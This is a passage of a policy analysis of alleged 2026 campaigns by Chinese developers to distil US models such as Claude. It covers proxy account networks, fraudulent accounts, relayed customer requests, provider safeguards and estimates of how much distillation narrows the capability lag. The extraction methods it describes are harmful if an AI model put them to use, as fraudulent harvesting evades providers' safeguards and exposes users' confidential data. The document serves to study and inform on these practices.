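On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum on what he called adversarial distillation. Its main charge, according to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, was that foreign entities based in China were using proxy accounts to extract capabilities from US models on an industrial scale. Kratsios added that this let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'* reported. The State Department then accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax by name in a cable, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction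 and distillation’*.

In a letter of 10 June to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, Anthropic also accused Alibaba, the developer of Qwen. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* puts the alleged extraction at more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

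Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later Kratsios wrote on X that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The accusation mattered commercially because K3 was the largest open-weight model yet released and Fable was Anthropic's best generally available one. If the accusation is true, Moonshot could probably have used Fable's outputs only late in K3's development, because Fable 5 was still new on 12 June, when Anthropic suspended it for every customer. This is feasible because fine-tuning on a teacher's answers can take days or less, but K3's base model must have come from another source.

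### The advisory of 8 September

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the US government's most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused six named companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok since at least late 2024.

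The table combines the agencies' summary with details from The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

| Developer | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, partly to train R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot | Millions of exchanges from mid-2025, drawing on 18 US models, for Kimi K2 and K3 |
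| Alibaba | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| MiniMax | Extraction of reasoning traces and data for reinforcement learning |
| StepFun | Extraction of reasoning and coding abilities in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies also challenged DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out what the company spent on data from distillation. That spending may have been small, since answers from teacher models are cheap. The figure would also leave out the much larger cost of developing the teacher models, which American companies had already paid.

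The agencies were careful about Beijing's role, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web points out, this is a hedged claim that officials knew, and the agencies did not allege that officials gave orders. CyberScoop's paraphrase, that political leaders tacitly encouraged the practice, goes further than the agencies' own wording. The agencies were much less cautious about the importance of distillation, calling it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. That is a claim about what caused Chinese progress, and logs of requests are not enough to prove or disprove it.

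The advisory officially backs the companies' accusations but is probably not independent of them. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic championed the investigation behind it. The agencies may also have their own intelligence, which they would have reasons not to publish.

### Anthropic's second set of counts

In the same week, Anthropic published a longer threat report that describes campaigns since February by seven Chinese developers and gives counts for five of them. The daily averages below divide each count by the number of days in its period, treating "May to July" as three full months.

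| Published | Developer | Exchanges | Window | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | no dates | – |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | no dates | – |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | no dates | – |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
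| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Adding these figures up would give a meaningless total, because Alibaba's two periods overlap by five weeks and the others range in length from two weeks to three months. Daily averages are a better guide. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high.

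The two figures for Alibaba can both be right, although they look contradictory. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges in the June letter fell in May and early June, more than 122 million would remain for the 56 days from 6 June to 31 July. That is about 2.2 million a day, below the peak of nearly 3 million a day that The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* also reports. Either Alibaba's traffic rose steeply after Anthropic accused it, which would suggest that public accusations are a weak deterrent, or Anthropic later recognised traffic that it had missed in June, which would suggest that early counts are unreliable.

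The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of training data, and 23 million exchanges could mean far fewer than 23 million training examples. Anthropic attributed 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, and says that most of them cleaned up text Zhipu had already collected. Zhipu also used Claude to grade outputs and write exercises. Some of the traffic from Moonshot and DeepSeek was their own customers' requests, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of these.

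The September report has better evidence about what developers did with Claude's answers after collecting them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, a Chinese company best known for computer vision, used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and then to launch and monitor training runs. Alibaba, it says, used Claude to help build its reinforcement learning systems. By asking Claude for help with the code, both companies showed Anthropic part of their training process. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used the harvested reasoning in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it doesn't explain how it knows which versions benefited.

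The report contains little evidence for the best-known accusation, that Moonshot distilled Fable. Anthropic describes the campaigns as aimed at its Opus models, a tier below Fable. In the ten-day sample of Moonshot's traffic that it discusses, the vast majority of requests went to Opus, and it gives no count for Fable. Caixin Global quotes the US agencies as saying that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable data. That may well be true, but the agencies have published no figure to support it.

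### Proxy services, bought transcripts and relayed customers

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Developers there mostly reach it through proxy services, also called transfer stations. These resellers open many accounts, often with false identities or stolen payment details, and pass their customers' requests through them. If the provider bans one account, another replaces it. Anthropic found a single network running more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

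Such sharing makes attribution harder. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so 25,000 "fraudulent accounts" may not all belong to one company. The sharing also means that the people who opened the accounts with stolen cards may have been resellers who sold access to the developer. How much the developer knew about the fraud would matter a good deal in court.

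A developer can also obtain a model's answers without sending it any requests. Some proxy services save their users' conversations, usually without telling them, and sell the transcripts. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts from data vendors. It also says MiniMax set up its own proxy service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, through a shell company that hid the connection. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted the conversations for training. That seems likely, though companies also resell access just to make money.

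Some Chinese developers are also accused of sending their own customers' requests to Claude. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests over ten days and returned Claude's answers as if its own model, Kimi, had written them. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi allegedly answered its users with its own model, but later replayed their sessions to Claude to produce training data. The relayed material included working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from a user whom Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military.

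A recipient state's lawful traffic would contain equally sensitive material, so its government would have good reason to insist that the provider not store or read its requests. Anthropic got much of its evidence by storing and reading requests.

### What Chinese documents confirm

The best evidence from outside the US companies is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, published on 17 November 2026 and carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. An April 2025 paper by Alibaba researchers describes a similar process for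 smaller Qwen models. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote examples in languages other than Chinese, and the researchers improved and graded these before training on them.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is appealing because a team can reuse the answer to one expensive query. The Chinese team asks an American model a hard question once, keeps the answer, and trains its own model on it.

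In July, Reuters had published a related review of more than 80 papers and patents, which ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026) summarises. The review found that researchers affiliated with the People's Liberation Army were training specialised models on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Part of the material came from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* treats distillation as a common and useful practice that some Chinese laboratories abuse.

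These documents are valuable because Chinese researchers wrote them for their own purposes and had no reason to support an American complaint. They show that Chinese institutions, including Alibaba, have trained models on the outputs of US models. The training they describe was done openly and on a small scale. Shanghai Jiao Tong's 5,000 answers are about one thirty-thousandth of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, and a published paper about GPT-4o is not evidence of false accounts or of a campaign against Claude.

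Reuters found official documents in which the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to spread AI through industry. In January 2026, for example, eight agencies issued a policy package that supports its use in manufacturing. None of the documents contains an instruction to companies to distil American models. This is consistent with the US agencies' suggestion that Beijing was aware, but also with a government that just wants small, cheap models.

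The number of exchanges, the link between particular accounts and companies, the use of Fable for Kimi K3 and Beijing's knowledge of the campaigns all remain allegations by US companies and agencies. The evidence for some of these allegations is detailed, and several accusers agree, but nobody without access to the logs has been able to check them.

### Beijing's answer and the companies' silence

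China first replied directly to the accusation about Kimi K3 in the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), dated 27 July. The spokesperson said the US claims "lack any actual evidence, have no legal backing" and amount to a double standard. According to the ministry, many US companies have themselves distilled Chinese models, and the US government ignores how soon Chinese models appear after American ones.

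The timing argument has some force against the idea that a company could copy a whole model in a few weeks, but less against the narrower claim that Moonshot fine-tuned a nearly finished model on a few weeks' worth of answers. The ministry named no American company when it alleged a double standard. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so a US developer would not need a false account to collect their outputs. The comparison therefore holds for the training method but not for the way the Chinese companies allegedly got access.

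In private, Chinese officials seem to have been less categorical. Reuters reports that US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The only detailed account of the exchange comes from a US official, who said the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitment.

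The companies have said very little. None of the six in the September advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web, while an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The companies' silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company that might face US sanctions has good reason to let its government respond, whether or not it did what Anthropic says.

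### The dispute over the word "attack"

Anthropic calls these campaigns "distillation attacks", and many US officials have adopted similar language. Critics object that the phrase makes a standard training method sound like a break-in. Fortune (2026) described the February accusations as part of a long-running debate about "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins".

The industry objected in an open letter on 24 July 2026, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Dell, IBM, Hugging Face and others signed. Microsoft (2026), another signatory, published the same text. The signatories urged policymakers not to "conflate legitimate model-development techniques with misappropriation" and described distillation as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. They also have commercial interests, since NVIDIA sells chips to anyone who trains models and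 several of the others build products on open-weight models. Meta, which also signed, released its own open-weight model on 10 August and highlighted its use of distillation in training, according to Caixin Global.

Despite their rhetoric, the two camps agree on several points. The letter acknowledges that unlawful extraction from closed models raises "legitimate concerns". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios as saying that legitimate distillation plays a vital role in open innovation, and the September advisory calls the technique legitimate and useful. Anthropic reserves the term "illicit distillation" for covert, industrial-scale campaigns without authorisation. The Shanghai Jiao Tong project would not meet that definition, even if it broke OpenAI's terms on training competing models, because it was small and its authors published it.

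Critics also say that American companies are poorly placed to complain. CyberScoop points out that several face lawsuits from artists, writers and news organisations over their training data. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global that US companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

Most of the alleged conduct that looks like an attack is separate from the training itself. Opening accounts with stolen cards is fraud, whatever the buyer wants the answers for. Using a proxy service to get around a regional ban breaks the provider's terms, and sending customers' confidential files to a foreign company without the customers' knowledge is a breach of trust. If a recipient state trained on the supplied model's answers under its own name, whether that was wrong would depend entirely on the supply agreement.

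## How much of the lag does distillation close?

Chinese developers have much less computing power than their American rivals, yet their best models are only months behind. US officials say distillation is a large part of the reason, while several people who build open models think its effect is overstated. Nobody has measured the effect directly. Rough estimates of how much distillation shortens the lag range from a few weeks to most of a year, and a few months seems most likely for the strongest Chinese developers.

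### Where the gap stands

The most systematic measurements come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A single benchmark, or standard set of test questions, is a poor ruler, because models soon answer nearly everything on it and developers move on to harder ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. It relies on item response theory, which Epoch AI describes as a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the statistics. In its basic form, the model is

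$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$ (its ECI), $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates these quantities from many models and benchmarks at once, so a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same score on an easy one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, has an ECI of 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, has an ECI of 150. Epoch AI reports that the highest ECI has risen by 14 points a year, or a little over one point a month, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

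Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In May 2026 it reported that open-weight models, the strongest of which were Chinese, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points since January. Mozilla also put the lag at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

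Epoch's two numbers for 2026, a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, are hard to reconcile. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress. Epoch likens the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Part of the explanation is probably that the lag depends on when it is measured. It is shortest on the day the follower releases a model and then grows until its next release. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. The first US model in Epoch's data with a higher score was Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. The best US model on that day was 6 points ahead, which is also about five months at the usual rate. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the lead grew to nearly 8 points.

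The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is equivalent to more than nine months of progress. Errors in different models' scores are probably correlated, so the gap between two models is more certain than either score. Even so, a difference of a month or two between estimates means little.

### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of tests can change which of two models ranks higher. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, compares Kimi K2.6 with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about two months earlier. K2.6 led by 54 to 53 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, so the commenter puts the gap at under two months. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 led by 3.7 points, or about three months of progress. K2.6 did better on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but worse on Terminal-Bench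 Hard, a set of command-line tasks.

Another commenter replied that Anthropic was already using a stronger model, Mythos, internally in February, and that counting it would put the true gap at about six months. This comparison is more relevant to a supply agreement, because the domestic lag is the gap to the provider's best model, released or not. Comparisons of public models will usually understate that lag.

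Any single number hides differences between subjects. The LessWrong post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ECI scale with four skills, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. Distillation probably makes the differences larger, since a developer collects answers in the subjects it cares about. A company that mostly collected coding answers could be very close to the frontier in coding and a year behind in other subjects, and its ECI would fall somewhere in between.

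Percentages are even harder to interpret. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of around 3%, the lowest on record. By the formula above, going from 90% to 93% on a test represents about three times as much added capability as going from 50% to 53%. So when both countries' models score near the top of a test, a small gap in scores can be a substantial gap in ability. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks differently, which makes their models look a bit closer to the frontier than they are.

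Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, after Epoch's May figures. At face value, its benchmark results put it level with US models that were between 7 and 49 days old, but *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* argues that this isn't enough to show that it had caught up. The essay prefers to compare the length of software task a model can complete, which has been doubling about every four months, so a Chinese model that manages tasks half as long is four months behind. In Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire calls K3 probably the most capable Chinese model, but cites a joint US–UK government assessment to dispute Moonshot's claim that it is comparable to Fable. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months on 12 November. The recent estimates mostly fall between four and nine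 months.

### The claims about distillation's share

The US government makes the strongest claim. Its September advisory treats distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, which implies that their models would be much further behind without it. Anthropic said in its February announcement, quoted in Interconnects, that competitors can use distillation to get powerful capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of developing them independently. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) uses the common term for this, free-riding. If Chinese companies are free-riding, denying them access to US models should widen the gap.

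Lambert disagreed in February 2026. He accepted that the harvested data was substantial, and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together got 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude, compared with 20 billion in the fine-tuning dataset for the open model Olmo 3. He said this could "meaningfully improve" a model's later training, but he wouldn't call it a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' abilities, and he doubted that anyone could easily express its effect as a time gap. He thinks of distillation mainly as a way to get more computing power, because a company that can't buy enough chips can pay to generate its training data through an API, which runs on the provider's chips. He therefore expects restrictions on chip sales to have far more effect than restrictions on distillation.

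Other model builders make this argument more bluntly. American laboratories pay human experts, through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese laboratories get similar material from American models because it is cheaper and quicker, but China has plenty of mathematicians, doctors and engineers who could write it instead. On this view, a developer that lost access to US models would face higher costs and some delay but would keep making progress.

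*America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, takes a middle position. It argues that distillation shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong base model and a nearly frontier one, but doesn't explain all of China's success with open models, because Chinese laboratories also have good researchers, substantial computing power and strong base models. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the "Months Behind" Myth in LLM Labs*, based on a week of conversations with people in the industry, offers a domestic explanation for how Chinese companies cover that stretch: DeepSeek publishes strong base models, and the others catch up by training them further.

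The US agencies and the sceptics disagree largely because they are considering different quantities. The agencies can observe how much Chinese companies use American outputs. The sceptics are considering how much worse Chinese models would be without those outputs, which depends on what the companies would do instead. A company with a good substitute could collect 20 million answers a month and still lose only a few weeks if the supply stopped.

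### Distillation against computing power

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) comes closest to estimating how much of the lag distillation closes. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The essay considers three ways companies in that position might make up for a tenfold disadvantage: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one.

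The essay finds little reason to think that the first two do. Inventing methods requires computing power for experiments, and the richest companies can also pay for the best researchers. Copying can be quick. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leaders can copy too, especially from open models, and they keep improving during the perhaps three months that a new training run takes.

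Distillation is different because the benefit goes mostly one way. The evidence on the size of that benefit is patchy. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's outputs, the gain was equivalent to several times the pre-training compute on GPQA, the science test, and to several orders of magnitude on MATH. Because the gain varies so much between the two tests, it is a poor guide to the gain in general ability. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's small models are another clue. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to the much cheaper GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the small models do noticeably worse on tests that rely heavily on factual recall. The essay concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can save several times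 the compute but probably not ten times.

That can be turned into months with an assumption about how fast the frontier moves. Suppose the leaders' effective compute (their computing power multiplied by how efficiently they use it) grows by a factor $g$ each year. A saving by a factor $s$ is then worth

$$\text{months saved} = 12 \times \frac{\ln s}{\ln g}$$

With $g = 10$, a number chosen for convenience, a fourfold saving equals about seven months of growth. It would equal ten months at fivefold growth and between five and six months at twentyfold growth.

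The same formula also provides a check, starting from the difference in computing power. The US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China according to Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and roughly seven times as much according to Wang. At tenfold annual growth, a ninefold disadvantage corresponds to a lag of about 11 months. If the measured lag is four to nine months, the factors offsetting the disadvantage together account for two to seven months. Those factors include distillation, published research, engineers' ingenuity, a narrower range of products and flattering benchmarks. Distillation could account for seven months only if the others contributed nothing, so the true figure is probably lower.

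This check is crude because a country's total computing power is not the compute that goes into a particular model. Slower growth would also raise all the figures, and at fivefold growth the offsets add up to between 7 and 12 months. Still, the check makes the two extreme positions less plausible. An effect of zero would be surprising given how much material the companies allegedly collected and how useful such material was in DeepSeek's own experiments. A gap of several years without distillation is hard to reconcile with a ninefold difference in computing power.

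### What would happen if the leader slowed down?

All these estimates assume that American companies keep releasing better models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the more important question is what the gap would become if the US slowed down to make its models safer. They divide Chinese capability into two parts. The home-grown part comes from domestic computing power, talent and data. The US-derived part comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers, and research help from US models. They single out distillation because it plausibly has a significant influence and is relatively easy to fix.

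The division matters because two companies with the same lag can respond very differently when the leader stops. A follower might be seven months behind and improving as fast as the leader. If its progress is all home-grown, it draws level seven months after the leader stops, then takes the lead. If half of its progress depended on new American models, it needs 14 months to draw level. If it can only imitate, it approaches the leader's last model but never passes it. The essay *America First* points out that some people believe both that China would overtake the US if the US slowed down alone and that Chinese progress comes from copying US models, two views that seem to be in tension. Most developers probably fall somewhere between fully home-grown progress and pure imitation, but nobody knows how much each contributes.

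A recipient state would face this situation if the provider stopped supplying or updating models. The state's lag at that point would be a poor predictor of its later lag. A state with its own research programme would keep improving, while one that had only distilled would stay near the level of the last model it was allowed to use.

### The slowdown of late 2026

The nearest thing to an experiment began in autumn 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil. Reuters reported the first effects on 26 November, in a story that The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.AI (Zhipu) had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy, according to *Moonshot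 reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the same Reuters reporting.

But a week earlier, the US government had also restricted these companies' access to computing power. Chinese developers had been able to use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this route. Anyone who ships US chips to a data centre outside the US now needs an export licence if the centre provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 750 H100 chips, or 330 of the newer B200s.

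The anonymous sources blame different delays on these two measures, and some of the delays haven't happened yet.

| Delay | Cause given | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 missed November; Z.AI then hoped for the end of the year | Partly the safeguards against distillation | Happened |
| GLM-5.5 slips to the first quarter of 2027 or later | The computing rule | Possible |
| Moonshot's work has slowed, by an unstated amount | The safeguards | Happened |
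| Moonshot's interval between major models grows from 6 months to 12 or more | Complete loss of overseas computing | Conditional |

The most striking figure, the doubling of Moonshot's release interval, is the projected effect of the company losing all its rented chips abroad, and has nothing to do with distillation. In that case Kimi K4 would arrive around the middle of 2027, a year after K3. GLM-5.5's slip of a month or two, from November to the end of the year, is the only dated delay that a source blames on the safeguards, and the source blames them only in part. GLM-5.5 is also designed to have about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.AI's stopgap release, GLM-5.4, and an increase that large can delay a project even without the safeguards.

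The timing helps a little to separate the causes. A model due in November must have been in training well before the rule took effect on the 19th, so the rule is unlikely to be the main reason Z.AI missed the date, though data centres may have begun to turn Chinese customers away in advance. After the 19th, the two causes overlap. A developer that loses its teacher model can generate more training data with its own model, but this takes chips, and losing chips as well makes it need the teacher more. The combined delay could therefore be longer than the two measures would cause separately, even when added together, and no one can divide it cleanly between them.

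The rule also affects the stages of training unequally. In about a day, 750 H100s could finish the 19,000-chip-hour fine-tuning run worked out earlier. In a year, they would deliver around 9 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice what Epoch estimates DeepSeek used for R1 but far too little for the largest models of 2026. Without a licence, a single data centre can therefore still support fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, but not the pre-training or large-scale reinforcement learning that a leading developer needs.

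The slowdown is a weak test of distillation's importance for two more reasons. Moonshot kept distilling after it lost its preferred teachers, so its experience shows at most how much switching to other teachers hurt it. And GLM-5.5 may have been trained on a good deal of data that Z.AI collected before the safeguards improved, since Anthropic's counts for the company cover June and July. The full effect, if there is one, would appear in models whose training began after the autumn.

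Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that the chip curbs and the distillation crackdown could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. That lag would be more than double Epoch's figure for early 2026 but within the range Wang gave before the rule took effect. A change of that size would be hard to detect unless the lag were measured the same way before and after the restrictions.

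### Can a student pass its teacher?

Imitation alone tends to produce a student weaker than its teacher, so a recipient that relied on it would usually have a domestic lag longer than its supply lag. A perfect imitator would match the teacher and repeat its mistakes. Real students do worse because they are usually smaller and have seen only a sample of what the teacher can do. The best of DeepSeek's Qwen students scored 3 points below R1 on MATH and 9 points below it on GPQA, where factual knowledge matters more, according to Epoch AI.

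A student can outperform its teacher if the developer trains it only on the teacher's correct answers. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem on 30% of its attempts. If the developer asks for eight attempts at each problem, the chance of getting at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.7^8, or about 94%. A student trained on only the correct solutions may succeed on more than 30% of its own first attempts. The developer needs a way to check answers, so this method works better for mathematics and programming than for legal advice or research plans.

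Reinforcement learning removes the limit because it rewards correct answers, whether or not the teacher would have given them. The teacher's examples matter mostly at the start. If a model solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts, 64 attempts have less than a 1% chance of including a success, so the training has almost nothing to reinforce. If the teacher's examples raise the success rate to one in 100, that chance rises to almost half. The student can then keep improving on problems that the teacher can't solve.

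Distilled models have surpassed their teachers inside companies. Lambert's example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model that was for a time better than the larger Opus. He attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus versions within Anthropic, and concludes in Interconnects that fast iteration and high-quality data can let a student surpass its teacher. He thinks it unlikely but not impossible that a Chinese model will pass the American frontier this way. The example is weaker evidence of what an outsider could do, because Anthropic had unlimited access to the teacher, and the reinforcement learning and other training that made Sonnet good took resources that few other organisations have.

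Passing the teacher is also much easier than passing the frontier. In the earlier example, a recipient with a supply lag of 9 months spent 3 months on distillation and ended up with a domestic lag of 16 months. Suppose it spends another 3 months on reinforcement learning, and the student ends up 2 months of progress better than the teacher. The lag is then 9 + 6 − 2 = 13 months, still more than a year, because the provider has also been improving for those 6 months. To catch up, the recipient would need to improve faster than the provider for a long time, which would depend more on computing power and researchers than on a teacher.

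### An experiment that would settle the size of the effect

No published study isolates how much distillation contributes to a leading model's capability. The experiments that compare training with and without a teacher use small models and a few benchmarks, and the commercial evidence doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of a company's other work.

A decisive study would train several copies of one base model with the same staff, software and budget. One copy would get no outputs from stronger models. Each of the others would get either answers from an open-weight teacher, answers from a closed frontier model, or answers with full reasoning traces. Every copy would then go through the same large reinforcement learning programme, because an early advantage from a teacher may shrink or disappear if that stage is long enough. The researchers would test all the copies on a broad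 set of new, private problems and measure how much extra compute the copy without a teacher needed to match the others. They would repeat this with older teachers and at several budgets, since a result for a company with 100,000 chips may not hold for one with 1,000.

The hardest part would be keeping AI-generated text out of the first copy's training data, because recent web data contains so much of it, including reasoning traces. The study would also be expensive, since the reinforcement learning would have to run at a realistic scale. An American laboratory could do the study most easily, using its own model as the teacher, but it has little reason to publish the result.

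The late-2026 measures could provide an easier but rougher answer. Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, whereas Moonshot rents computing abroad and has been looking for more in Europe. Both face the same safeguards, but Moonshot is much more exposed to the Commerce Department's rule. If both companies' 2027 models fall behind by similar amounts, the safeguards are the more likely cause, but if only Moonshot's fall behind, limited access to chips is more likely. Two companies are a very small sample, and Moonshot's switch to other teachers complicates the comparison, but repeated ECI scores for their next few models would still be better evidence than anonymous accounts of a delay.

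### A recipient with much less computing power than China

All of this evidence concerns companies in a country with perhaps a ninth of America's computing power. Many recipient states would have far less. Under the same assumption of tenfold growth a year, a state with a hundredth of the provider's computing power would be 24 months behind because of that gap alone. A fourfold saving from distillation would reduce this lag to about 17 months. A Chinese company would gain the same seven months or so, but for this state they would be less than a third of the lag.

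The saving could also be smaller than fourfold, because a poor state may have to train a small student. Epoch's essay says it would be surprising if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Such a state also couldn't afford much of the reinforcement learning that lets a student surpass its teacher. But with lawful access, it would not have to evade safeguards, and it could openly use the supplied model to write training code and fix failed runs. tilmanr and Schaeffer list this use as one form of US-derived help.

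For most recipients, the realistic alternative to distillation is to download an open-weight model. Running a large one is much cheaper than training it. At one byte per parameter, a 3-trillion-parameter model takes up 3 terabytes, which fits in the memory of about 40 H100s. If the best open-weight models are four months behind the frontier, as Epoch found in early 2026, and the supplied model is nine months behind, the state can start from a better model than the one it was supplied. Distilling from the supplied model might still help with particular subjects or ways of working, but it would do little to reduce the overall lag.

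How much distillation from a supplied model adds depends on whether companies keep publishing strong open-weight models. Epoch AI notes that developers change their minds about publishing them and that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. If the leading open-weight models fell a year or more behind, the supplied model would become the best teacher the recipient could get, and distillation from it would account for much more of what the state could build.

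## What does a distilled model give a state that the supplied model does not?

A distilled model adds little for everyday work, since the one in the earlier example was 16 months behind the provider's best model and the supplied model was only 9 months behind. It is valuable because the state holds its weights, so the state can run it on its own computers for as long as it likes, keep its questions private, remove any safeguards and train the model further.

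### Control over the model

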